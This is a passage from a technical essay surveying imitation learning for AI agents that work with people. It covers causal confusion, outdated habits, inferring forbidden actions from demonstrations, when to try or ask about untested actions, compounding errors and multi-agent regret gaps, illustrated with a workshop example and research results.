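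Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and chose the unoptimised predictor's teaching over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of pairs, and over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. The experiment supports the claim that optimisation can amplify simple behaviour that a person would rarely show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether policies with nearly the highest reward are generally simple.

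Their proposed remedy is a more pessimistic predictor. An ordinary one averages over the models that could explain the person's behaviour, whereas this one gives each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models gives it. For example, suppose there are two leading models with equal weight:

| Action | First model | Second model | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
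| B | 10% | 15% | 12.5% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 0% |

The lowest values add up to 90%, and the agent asks the person for help the other 10% of the time. If the first model is right, the person never takes action C, and neither will any agent whose divergence from the pessimistic predictor is finite. This works as long as the correct model is among the leading ones, which happens with high probability if the designer keeps enough of them. The agent rarely asks for help as time goes on, but somebody has to be available when it does. There is no practical way yet to compute this predictor for a large model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

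### Habits the partner has dropped

People often avoid an action because they used to take it and it went badly. Suppose the partner sawed on wet and dry floors alike until it had an accident, and has never sawed on a wet floor since. If the records contain 900 wet rounds from before the accident and 100 from after it, an agent that copies the partner and can see whether the floor is wet will saw on 90% of wet floors. The records would need another 8,000 wet rounds in which the partner doesn't saw to bring this down to 10%.

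Designers can give recent records more weight. If a record's weight halves every 100 wet rounds, then after 300 wet rounds without the old habit, that habit has at most 12.5% of the total weight. But the copy is learning from the equivalent of about 145 wet rounds, which makes its estimates of everything that hasn't changed less certain.

Code completion has this problem because software libraries keep changing. When maintainers deprecate a function, they tell programmers to stop using it, but years of public code still contain it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models used deprecated functions at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries.

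Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, tried to remove such habits from three small code models, using more than 7,000 cases in which a model had produced a deprecated function. They compared eight unlearning methods, which make the old function less likely without prescribing a replacement. Some of the methods that suppressed the old functions most strongly also damaged the models' other coding behaviour, while gentler methods left more of the old habit in place. The best compromise was gradient difference, which trains the model away from the examples to forget while continuing to train it on examples to keep. Functions deprecated after a model's training data ended were much harder to remove. Unlearning also requires someone to know which habits are out of date, and people, unlike libraries, don't usually publish a list.

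*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people's preferences change by following 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six related preferences before and after an event they had planned. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

They used these figures to generate six-month conversation histories for simulated users, who mentioned life events without stating their current preferences. All 25 language models tested chose the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been spread evenly over the wrong answers. The highest accuracy was 52.8%, though the test included only questions that five models had got wrong without the history. Adding one sentence that stated the change in preference raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage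 points. The models were choosing replies to suit a user, not copying the user's actions, so the result shows only that old records can mislead an assistant that also has newer evidence.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) found that treating a person's behaviour as fixed was harmful when the person was still learning. Programs that modelled the person as a learner mostly did well, even when they had the details of the learning process wrong. In several tasks, they could infer more from a learner than from someone whose behaviour never changed.

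### Mistaken causes

A copy can have perfect sensors and up-to-date records and still learn the wrong reason for an action. Suppose the workshop agent can see the floor and hear a dust extractor, which the partner always switches on just before sawing. The rules "saw when the floor is dry" and "saw when the extractor is running" have the same log-loss on the records, so the copy could learn either one. If someone runs the extractor to clear the air when the floor is wet, a copy that learned the extractor rule will saw.

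*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An agent trained to copy the driver learns to brake when the light is on if it can see the dashboard, a mistake researchers call causal confusion. It predicts the driver's recorded actions well, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the agent doesn't stop for a pedestrian. An agent that can't see the dashboard has to watch the road, and it drives better.

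The same pattern appears in results from an earlier study, in which imitating agents learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One agent received the car's recent path as an extra input.

| Copy | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

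The copy with more information predicted the driver better but had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely. A likely reason is that the recent path shows what the driver has just done, and drivers usually keep doing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, because the agent repeats its own previous action.

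De Haan and colleagues then deliberately created the problem in five simple control tasks and video games by showing the copy its previous action. To fix it, they trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then searched for the right subset. In one version of the search, the agent tried different subsets and recorded its total score. This found the true causes within tens of trials in two of the tasks. The method needs inputs that keep different facts separate, and it worked less well when the researchers deliberately mixed them. It also needs a safe place to practise, because some of the trial policies will act on misleading cues like the dashboard light.

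Later remedies use extra information from the demonstrator. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee while a bowl is always next to the cup, so it may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) addresses this kind of error by training the agent to attend to what the demonstrator looked at, which requires recording their gaze.

The problem still affects large robot models. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, added a small network to a fixed robot model to correct its movements. Whenever the robot went wrong, a human operator took over, and the small network learned the difference between the operator's action and the one the robot had planned. If this network sees the planned action, it can cancel the plan and try to learn the operator's whole action from a handful of examples. In a simulated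 task where the robot had to place a soft pad, it succeeded in 57.5% of trials without the small network, 40% with a network that saw the planned action, and 95% with one that saw only the size of the planned movement. This fix is specific to their design, and Guo and colleagues describe causal confusion as "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

### Asking the partner

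A designer can also ask the demonstrator what to do in situations the records don't cover. De Haan and colleagues had their agent ask an expert only about the situations in which its candidate policies disagreed most. In two control tasks, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about the situations the learner gets into. To reach a similar score, DAgger needed hundreds of answers in one task and tens of thousands in the other. Asking the expert didn't work in the video games, where only the trial runs did.

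Collecting more of the expert's answers for training can correct a mistaken cause, because the expert will say "brake" whether or not the light is on, but it can't make up for something the agent never sees. If the workshop partner labelled another thousand rounds, it would mark about 800 of them "saw", and a copy that couldn't see the floor would still saw 80% of the time. The agent has to ask before it acts, because the partner's answer then reflects the current state of the floor. If each question loses the agent 0.1 points, an agent that asks every time and follows the answer earns 1.7 points a round.

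## Telling an avoided action from an untried one

When the partner isn't there to answer, the agent has only its records, which can look the same for a useful action and a dangerous one. Suppose the workshop agent can see that the floor is wet. Two of the four actions, bringing the crate and sawing, never appear in its records of wet rounds. Bringing the crate would earn 0.8 points and sawing would lose 10. If the agent avoids every action missing from the records, it misses the points for bringing the crate, but if it tries whatever is missing, it will eventually saw on a wet floor and lose 10 points.

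### Why an action is missing

Suppose a partner who knew about some action, and was free to take it, would choose it 20% of the time. The chance of seeing 20 choices without it is then

$$0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$$

or about 1.2%, so something has very probably ruled the action out. But the partner may avoid the action because it does harm, may never have thought of it, or may be unable to perform it. Each of these predicts the same empty record. Suppose the agent starts out 70% confident that the partner is free and informed, and gives each of the other explanations 10%.

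| Explanation | Before the records | Chance of 20 choices without the action | After the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner knows of it and is free to take it | 70% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Forbidden, because it does harm | 10% | 100% | 32.5% |
| Unknown to the partner | 10% | 100% | 32.5% |
| Impossible for the partner | 10% | 100% | 32.5% |

Another thousand records would bring the first row close to zero and leave the other three equal.

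The agent can learn more by looking at other situations. The partner saws on dry floors, so it knows about the saw and can use it, and the wet floor must be what stops it. The crate appears nowhere in the records, so the agent can't make the same comparison for it. But the crate's absence isn't surprising, since a partner who knows the order has no use for it. The 1.2% applies only to an action the partner would have wanted to take.

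### Inferring prohibitions from what a partner passes up

Inverse constraint learning methods infer prohibitions from rewarding actions that a demonstrator passed up. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that earns more reward the faster it reaches a goal. Two bridges lead to the goal, and an expert takes the longer route because a lion is sitting on the other bridge. An agent trained in a simulator without the lion would take the shorter route and be eaten. If it noticed that the expert was giving up reward, it could conclude that the shorter route was off limits, even without knowing why.

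Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. Let $\xi$ be a whole sequence of situations and actions, with total reward $R(\xi)$. They assume that a demonstrator with no constraints follows $\xi$ with probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, so better sequences are more likely but mistakes happen. A set of constraints $C$ removes some sequences and scales up the rest. The likelihood of $N$ demonstrations $D$ that all respect $C$ is

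$$P(D \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{R(\xi_i)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi)}$$

and it is zero if any demonstration breaks $C$. The demonstrations fix the numerators, so the most likely constraints are those that shrink $Z(C)$ the most. If a free demonstrator would have broken $C$ with probability $p$, adding $C$ multiplies the likelihood by

$$(1-p)^{-N}$$

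Suppose an action never appears in 20 demonstrations. If a free demonstrator would have taken it 20% of the time, its absence is about 87 times more likely when the action is forbidden than when it is allowed. For an action they would have taken 1% of the time, the ratio is only 1.2.

Taken alone, this likelihood is highest when the learner forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do, which is the rule that loses the crate. Scobee and Sastry therefore add constraints one at a time:

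1. Work out how a demonstrator with no constraints would behave, given the reward.
2. For each situation, action or feature of the environment, calculate the share of sequences that would include it.
3. Discard every candidate that appears in a demonstration, and forbid the remaining one with the largest share.
4. Repeat with the new constraint in place, and stop when another constraint would barely bring the predicted behaviour closer to the demonstrations.

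They tested this on a 9 × 9 grid where an agent could move in eight directions and earned more for shorter routes. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden type of ground, a forbidden move and forbidden squares. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so an agent would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed.

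Sixteen volunteers were also recorded walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm had learned the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty, and it was given no information about the obstacle. It found an obstruction in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others.

In the workshop, this reasoning can lead the agent to treat the saw and the crate differently. Suppose the agent knows what each action earns on a dry floor and assumes that a wet floor doesn't change those earnings. It then expects the partner to saw for 2 points, but on wet floors the partner fetches the matching part for 1 point, so the agent concludes that sawing on wet floors is forbidden. Bringing the crate would have earned less than 1 point, so a partner who always takes the best permitted action would never do it, and the agent has no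 reason to think it is forbidden. The agent is more likely to wrongly rule out the crate if it expects its partner to make mistakes. If it expected the partner to bring the crate in one wet round out of five, 20 rounds without it would be strong evidence that the crate is forbidden too.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Researchers generally deal with this by assuming the reward is known and looking for the smallest set of constraints that fits. Anwar and colleagues did this with a neural network, penalising it for forbidding too much. The network learned from a simulated four-legged robot to stay out of one region. They then applied the learned constraint to two other robots, one of which had two disabled legs, and both performed as well as experts. Two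 rival methods also kept the robots out of the region, but they forbade so much else that the robots got less reward than ones trained without constraints.

Many methods of this kind require trial actions during training, some of which break the constraint being learned. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid this by learning how the robot moves from the expert's records, then simulating small changes to the expert's actions. If a change would have earned more reward, they treat it as a violation. They prove that this is correct if the expert always finds the best permitted course of action and the simulation and estimates of future reward are exact. In five simulated robot tasks, robots trained with their constraints committed 35% to 97% fewer violations than robots trained with an earlier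 method, which also needed records of possibly unsafe behaviour.

### Options the demonstrator missed or couldn't use

The proof by Zhang and colleagues requires an expert who overlooks nothing. In the network game studied by Brinkmann and colleagues, 595 of the 600 people who played without machines never used the best plan. If a constraint learner had only those 595 records and assumed that the players knew all their options, it would infer that the plan was forbidden.

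*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines this kind of mistake in robots that infer what people want. In its example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts. A customer notices only the expensive one, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the customer considered both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

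Freedman and colleagues measured the loss from such errors in simulated grids containing lava, by comparing each robot with one that knew which routes the human had considered. When a robot credited the human with extra options, but the best route was one the human had considered, it did slightly better on average (a loss of −0.04). When the best route was among the options the human had missed, the average loss was 0.23. It rose to 2.06 when the robot also overlooked some of the options the human did have, and the worst case lost 24.7. In such cases, the human's choice can be the worst of the options the robot assumes the human considered, so the robot infers the opposite of what the human wants. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, because most errors were too small to change the robot's route. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots could ask people which options they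 had considered.

Constraint learning also has trouble separating forbidden actions from impossible ones. Scobee and Sastry deliberately treat them alike. Their example is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because its engine is too weak. The difference doesn't matter for predicting that car's behavior, but an agent driving a more powerful car should obey the speed limit and needn't copy the slow acceleration.

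Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, assume the opposite, that the demonstrator would have done better if the controls had allowed it. They collected demonstrations with a joystick that moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time. Their method ignores the demonstrator's actions and rewards the robot for reaching situations that came closer to the end of a demonstration. When the robot's own path passes through new situations between familiar ones, the method estimates their progress from the familiar ones on either side. The trained arm picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for behaviour cloning.

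In a simpler test, the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, and went along the top of a grid and down the right side. The agent could also move diagonally, and it learned to cut straight across. A constraint learner that assumed the demonstrator could move diagonally too would have treated the detour as evidence that the diagonal was forbidden. If there had been a hazard in the middle of the grid, the constraint learner would have been right, and the agent that cut across would have run into the hazard. Neither agent could tell from the route alone whether the demonstrator had been free to take the diagonal, so the designers had to know.

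### Infants and the toy dog

Infants seem to take this kind of freedom into account by their first birthday. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues (2006), in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, showed 32 infants a toy dog and a cardboard house with a door and a wide chimney. An adult walked the dog up to the door, paused, backed away and made it jump in through the chimney. The door was locked for half of the infants and open for the other half. The adult then opened the door if it was locked, gave the infant the dog and said, "Now you." Each infant had two turns.

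| Door during the demonstration | Infants who used the chimney at least once | Infants who used the door at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 13 of 16 (81%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Locked | 7 of 16 (44%) | 13 of 16 (81%) |

When the door was locked, the adult had to use the chimney, and the lock no longer mattered once it was the infant's turn. When the door was open, the adult presumably had a reason for choosing the chimney, and the infants copied that choice more often than when it was locked (p = 0.03). More than half of them still used the door, so they didn't treat it as forbidden. Infants who used both ways in a single turn always started with the door. The study was small, and the difference came mainly from the second turn, as the two groups did not differ significantly on the first.

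Schwier and colleagues adapted a 2002 experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their heads too, compared with 21% when she had been holding a blanket around herself. Researchers call this selective copying "rational imitation". Several studies have replicated it, but researchers disagree about its cause.

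Király, Csibra and Gergely, in *Beyond rational imitation*, repeated the lamp experiment with 69 infants aged 14 months. They found the difference again when the adult looked at the infants and spoke to them, but not when the infants only watched her from a play area. They concluded that infants copy an odd action when they take it as a lesson. They also criticised the original explanation, which two of them had helped propose, because it counted both copying and not copying as rational and was therefore very hard to refute.

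Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) review two other explanations in *Rational imitation for robots*. One is that infants find it harder to imitate someone leaning forward without using their hands, and the other is that the two demonstrations draw different amounts of attention. Neither fits all the results. In one study, 12-month-olds tended to ignore the head touch when the adult's hands were fixed to the table, but 9-month-olds did not. If the movement were too difficult, the younger infants should have had at least as much trouble with it.

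### A robot that copies only unforced detours

Vanderelst and Winfield also built a robot version of rational imitation. One humanoid robot walked to a goal while another tracked its path. The second robot then planned its own route from the same starting point, taking into account any obstacles that had been in the first robot's way. It compared the energy cost of the observed path, $E(o)$, with that of its own plan, $E(a)$, using path length as a stand-in for energy:

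$$\Delta E = |E(o) - E(a)|$$

If the difference was small, the obstacles explained the path, and the second robot copied only the goal. If it was large, the second robot added the midpoint of the observed path as an extra stop and planned again, adding more stops until the costs roughly matched. The second robot went straight to the goal from its own starting position when the first had made a detour around obstacles, but copied the same detour when the first had made it across open floor.

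The same rule helped the robot learn an action it had been missing. In another experiment, the robot always took a long way round because its planner ignored part of the floor. After watching the other robot walk straight across that part, it did the same.

This robot could see every obstacle, whereas the agent in the workshop may not see the reason for its partner's detour. According to Gergely, in *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, one-year-olds can infer a hidden obstacle if it would explain the path someone takes. A constraint learner makes a similar inference, and both depend on the assumption that the person would otherwise have taken the efficient path.

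### When a trial pays

If the agent can't work out why an action is missing, it can try it once and see. Suppose a good action adds 0.3 points in every remaining round, and a bad one costs 10 points once, after which the agent never repeats it. With $T$ rounds left and a probability $q$ that the action is bad, a trial is worth

$$(1-q) \times 0.3\,T - 10\,q$$

on average, which is positive if

$$q < \frac{0.3\,T}{0.3\,T + 10}$$

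| Rounds left | Try the action if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 100 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 97% |

An action that is probably bad can still be worth trying once when many rounds remain, because the agent can use a discovery in every later round, while a mistake does harm only once. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe a learning algorithm that makes a related trade-off between staying cautious and favouring rewarding behaviour that may include unsafe steps.

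Asking the partner first is usually better still. Suppose a question costs 0.1 points and the partner knows whether the action does harm. The agent then avoids the 10-point loss, so asking beats trying whenever $10q$ is more than 0.1, which means whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. The agent in the earlier example gave a 32.5% chance to the action being forbidden. If the action is good under every other explanation, its average gains are:

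| Rounds left | Never try it | Try it | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −1.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 17.0 | 20.2 |

If the partner has never thought of the action, its answer is less useful because it can't say whether the action is safe. But it can still say that it hasn't been avoiding the action, which removes the main reason for suspicion. If one in ten actions that are new to the partner is harmful, a trial is worthwhile even with only 10 rounds left.

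An agent can also set its partner a task to help find out whether the partner is avoiding an action or just hasn't tried it. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that chooses where a demonstration should start and end, so that the demonstrator's route reveals as much as possible about the constraints. In the workshop, the agent could hide the colour of the order from its partner on a wet day, which would make the crate the partner's best option too. If the partner brought the crate, the agent would know that it was allowed. If the partner still fetched a single part, the agent would know that something was keeping the partner from using the crate, but would have to ask what it was.

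### Harm that can't be undone

The trial calculation assumes that the agent can take a 10-point loss and carry on. Suppose instead that a bad trial closes the workshop for good, when the pair has been earning 2.6 points a round. The loss is now $2.6\,T$, and the agent should try the action only if

$$q < \frac{0.3\,T}{0.3\,T + 2.6\,T} = \frac{0.3}{2.9} \approx 10\%$$

With 100 rounds left, the acceptable chance of harm falls from 75% to about 10%. Having more rounds left no longer justifies a greater risk, because a bad trial would ruin those rounds too. Waiting also becomes more attractive, because an agent that puts off the trial loses at most 0.3 points a round and can still try the action once it knows more.

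Some harms, such as a serious injury, shouldn't be traded against points. A designer can limit the total chance of causing one. This limit has to cover all the agent's trials together, since small risks add up. An agent that tests 20 missing actions, each with a 5% chance of irreversible harm, has a 64% chance of causing it at least once. To keep the total below 5%, the risk per trial could be no more than about 0.26%.

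## When the partner reacts to the copy

Most of the calculations so far treat the partner's behaviour as fixed. In live play, the agent's actions affect which situations come up, and the partner may behave differently after seeing how the agent acts. A copy can therefore predict the recorded actions almost perfectly and still do badly at the shared task.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task lasts $H$ steps and earns 1 point a step when all goes well. The copy makes a mistake at each step with probability $\varepsilon$. Its first mistake takes it somewhere the records don't cover, and it earns nothing from then on. A mistake at step $t$ loses that step and all later ones, so for small $\varepsilon$ the average loss is about

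$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H-t+1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon H^2$$

If the copy makes an average of one mistake per thousand steps, it loses about 4.9 points in a 100-step task and 368 points in a 1,000-step task. If it could recover from each mistake after losing 1 point, it would lose only 0.1 points in the shorter task and 1 point in the longer one.

Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the loss is at most on the order of $\varepsilon H^2$, and that it can be this large even in a task with only three situations. DAgger asks the expert during training, which can reduce this to the order of $\mu\varepsilon H$, where $\mu$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. DAgger therefore helps most in tasks where mistakes are easy to repair.

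Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning can do better than the classic bound suggests. They studied cloning with the log-loss, and bounded the chance that the copy departs from the expert at any point in the task, instead of its average error per step. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a model that uses the same parameters at every step, the loss is at most on the order of

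$$\frac{H \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded runs and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could represent, one of which must be the expert's. The loss now grows in proportion to the length of the task, not to its square. If the model learns a separate policy for each step, the square returns. Foster and colleagues also prove that asking the expert during training can't improve on this in general without further assumptions about the policies.

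Tests of the result used a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that the maximum total didn't depend on task length. The copy's shortfall stayed the same in longer walking tasks and shrank slightly in longer games.

The improvement is less certain when the expert is a person, because people vary what they do. With variable experts, error that grows with the square of the task's length can be unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to repair. A small clone may also be unable to represent a person's policy. Accumulated error probably still helps explain why cloned Overcooked players get stuck and cloned Minecraft builders work slowly. The theorems also cover only a single learner in a task whose rules never change, and a partner who adapts to the copy changes those rules.

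### When the partner changes too

*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a team leader, Alice, has an AI assistant that hands out work. The assistant ignores the constraints her colleagues told it about, so they stop mentioning them. A human assistant would notice the silence and ask. But the AI learned from conversations between people, in which colleagues rarely had a reason to go silent, so it has no examples of what to do and keeps assigning work without asking.

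More recordings of people working with good human assistants wouldn't necessarily help, because good assistants don't provoke this silence.

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, studied the problem using a coordinator that privately recommends an action to each player, much as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. A learner copies the recommendations of an expert coordinator. Let $J_i(\sigma)$ be player $i$'s average score when everyone follows coordinator $\sigma$, and let $\sigma_E$ be the expert. The value gap is the most that any player loses when the copy replaces the expert and everyone obeys:

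$$\max_i \big[J_i(\sigma_E) - J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

But players may not obey. Let $J_i(\sigma,\phi_i)$ be player $i$'s score if that player alone departs from the recommendations according to some rule $\phi_i$. The regret of a coordinator is the most that any player could gain by departing:

$$R(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i} \big[J_i(\sigma,\phi_i) - J_i(\sigma)\big]$$

The regret gap is $R(\sigma) - R(\sigma_E)$, the extra incentive to depart under the copy.

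With only one player, the two gaps are always equal, because the best score that player could reach by ignoring the advice is the same under either coordinator and cancels out. With several players, the gaps can differ as much as the length of the task allows, because what one player gains by ignoring the advice depends on what the coordinator then tells the others.

### A perfect match with a large regret gap

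Tang and colleagues prove this with a game for two players who share a score. At every step, each player makes one of three moves, labelled A, B and C here.

From the start, two A moves take the pair to a lower road, where no step earns anything. If the first player makes move B instead, the pair reaches a junction. From there, if the first player makes move B and the second makes move A, they reach an upper road, where every step earns 1 point. If the second player makes move C instead, the first player can't get them to the upper road.

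| Situation | Expert recommends | Copy recommends | In the expert's records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A and A | A and A | Yes |
| Junction | C and C | A and A | No |
| Lower road | The same as the copy | The same as the expert | Yes |

When both players obey, they take the lower road under either coordinator. The copy gives the same recommendations as the expert in every situation they reach, so the value gap is zero.

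Suppose the first player makes move B at the start and at the junction, while the second player obeys. Under the expert, the second player makes move C at the junction and the pair earns nothing, so the first player gains nothing by disobeying. Under the copy, the second player makes move A and the pair reaches the upper road. The first player gains $H-2$ points, or 98 in a task of 100 steps. This difference would never appear in records of obedient players, however many were collected, because obedient players never reach the junction.

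The theorem shows that even a perfect match doesn't limit the incentive to depart, but it doesn't show that departing does harm. The players in this game share a score, so the first player's disobedience earns both of them 98 points, and the copy's mistaken advice at the junction happens to help them.

For a shared-goal task, the reverse case is the worrying one. Suppose there were no upper road, and two A moves at the junction led to a road that lost a point at every step. A partner who accidentally made move B at the start would lose nothing with the expert but 98 points with the copy. Both the value gap and the regret gap would be zero, because obedient players never reach the junction and nobody would go there on purpose. Neither gap measures the pair's score after an unexpected move, which is what matters to the partner. In both cases, the cause is that the copy doesn't know what the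 expert would do at the junction.

### Covering the missing situations

The learner can get this information from records that already cover the missing situations or from an expert it can ask.

For the first remedy, Tang and colleagues assume that the expert spends at least a share $\beta$ of its time in every situation. If a clone's average error is $\varepsilon$, its regret gap is then at most on the order of

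$$\frac{\varepsilon u H}{\beta}$$

where $u$ is the most that a single departure can change the score when the expert is coordinating. If the rarest situation takes up one step in a thousand, the bound is a thousand times larger than $\varepsilon uH$. Their algorithm MALICE removes the factor $1/\beta$ by giving more weight to errors in situations that departing players would reach more often than the expert did. It still needs some records of every situation, because no weight can correct for a situation that never appears.

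The second remedy, BLADES, extends the DAgger algorithm. It simulates the ways each player might deviate, queries the expert for its recommendations in the resulting situations, and trains on the answers. Its regret gap is also at most on the order of $\varepsilon uH$, and it doesn't need the expert to have visited every state.

Both algorithms are hard to run because they go through every possible way of departing, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the number of situations (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Equilibria from Data*). With three moves and ten situations, one player has $3^{30}$ ways, or about 206 trillion. The paper presents two algorithms that avoid this list but still ask an expert. It also proves that a learner with neither adequate coverage nor an expert to ask can be left with a large gap, even if it has unlimited records and knows exactly how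 actions change the situation.

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, introduced MAIL-WARM, an algorithm that needs to ask the expert far fewer questions. Only one of the two earlier algorithms could compute best responses without outside help, and halving the remaining gap with it could take 256 times as many questions. With MAIL-WARM, halving the gap takes only four times as many. The algorithm first practises reaching every situation it can, without using any reward, and then asks the expert about those situations.

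The same paper shows that a copy can be vulnerable even in a game with only three situations. The second player chooses between a safe situation and one where the players have to outguess each other. Choosing the guessing situation is a mistake against the expert, so the expert's records never include it. That choice works better against a copy, which has no examples of how to play there. The records therefore have to cover moves that would be mistakes against the expert as well as sensible ones.

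Those results treat every situation as unrelated to the others, but a model can often apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* that cloning then needs coverage only of the features that describe the situations. The features must still distinguish situations that call for different actions, because features that made every situation look identical would be perfectly covered but produce a useless copy. A neural-network version of their method that could query the expert clearly outperformed cloning at Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

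These three papers are mostly about games between opponents, who have a reason to look for a copy's weak points. A partner doesn't, so the worst cases are probably rarer in shared-goal tasks. But a partner can still reach a situation unfamiliar to the copy, by accident or by trying something new.

*Matching Multiple Experts* shows that cloning is safe when each expert's policy is the best one whatever the other players do, because the partner's errors then don't change what an agent should do. The workshop met this condition because each action earned its own points. In the two-job game, by contrast, if the partner goes from taking job 1 in 51% of rounds to 49%, the agent's best response switches from always taking job 2 to always taking job 1.

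The paper also warns against matching only how much time the players spend in each situation. In one cooperative game, the copies make different moves from the experts but spend exactly the same share of time in each of three situations. The experts earn an average of 2/3 of a point per step, while the copies lose 1 point.

### Imitate, then commit

An agent can't cover every situation in a long conversation, because each exchange multiplies the number of possible histories. Çelikok and colleagues propose that an agent should imitate people only long enough to learn its partner's type (the partner's private preferences about how to do the work), and then commit to a strategy that suits those preferences.

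Their model is a game repeated for $T$ rounds. The two players can have different payoffs, so it is broader than a shared-goal task, but the agent's aim is to keep the partner's payoff high. The records show people from some population playing with one another, with each player's type labelled. The proposal relies on two assumptions about that population:

- **Consistency.** Whatever the other player does, a person's average payoff is nearly as high as the best single action would have earned in hindsight.
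- **Compatibility.** When two people from the population play together, they do nearly as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both of them.

Neither assumption is enough alone. People who were only consistent could settle into a poor arrangement and would have no reason to reveal their types. People who were only compatible might begin with a kind of handshake and refuse to cooperate for the rest of the game after one mistake, so an outsider would have to imitate them perfectly to the end.

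With both assumptions, the agent can proceed in four steps:

1. Build an imitation policy from the records, by counting what people of each type did after each history of play.
2. Follow that policy for the first $\tilde T$ rounds and record both players' actions.
3. From those actions, work out a set of fixed strategies, with a probability for each, such that a partner who responds well to them would on average earn at least as much as in the opening rounds. Draw one of them at random.
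4. Play that strategy for all the remaining rounds.

Step 4 works because of consistency. In the two-job game, an agent that always takes job 2 makes job 1 the better choice for its partner, and a consistent partner will come to choose it. The agent no longer has to know what a person would do next. Çelikok and colleagues describe this as trying to "coerce" the partner, a fair word even though the strategy is meant to benefit the partner.

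They prove that the partner's expected shortfall, compared with the least favourable of those good equilibria, is at most the sum of three terms. One covers the small chance that the assumptions fail, and another covers how far people fall short of perfect consistency and compatibility. The third is the imitation error in the opening rounds, which shrinks as the number of records $K$ grows but increases very quickly with $\tilde T$. For $N$ possible actions and $|\Theta|$ types, it is at most

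$$\frac{N^{2(\tilde T+1)}\,|\Theta|\,\tilde T^2 \log K}{K}$$

With two actions and two types, 10 million recorded games reduce this term to about 0.33 for five rounds of imitation. Ten rounds would need about 63 billion games for the same value. The term doesn't depend on the total length $T$, so a longer collaboration doesn't need more recorded games as long as the opening imitation phase stays short.

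The result is theoretical, and nobody has tested the strategy with people. Real records seldom label people's preferences, and Alice's colleagues might give up on an assistant that stopped adapting after the first week. The strategy also works only if the opening rounds last long enough for two people to reach a good arrangement, which may take longer than the agent can spend imitating.

### An agent that convinces itself

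An agent that watches its partner to learn the goal can also be misled by its own actions, like the copy that sawed once and took this as a sign that the floor was dry. In the example of the hall, the agent gave a 70% chance to a lecture and 30% to a dinner. Suppose the partner knows which event it is and brings the right furniture 90% of the time. Because a lecture is more likely, the agent carries in chairs three times while the partner is out of the room. If it then treats those choices as if the partner had made them, its belief in a lecture rises to 99.9%, although it has learned nothing about the event.

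The partner then returns and brings in a table.

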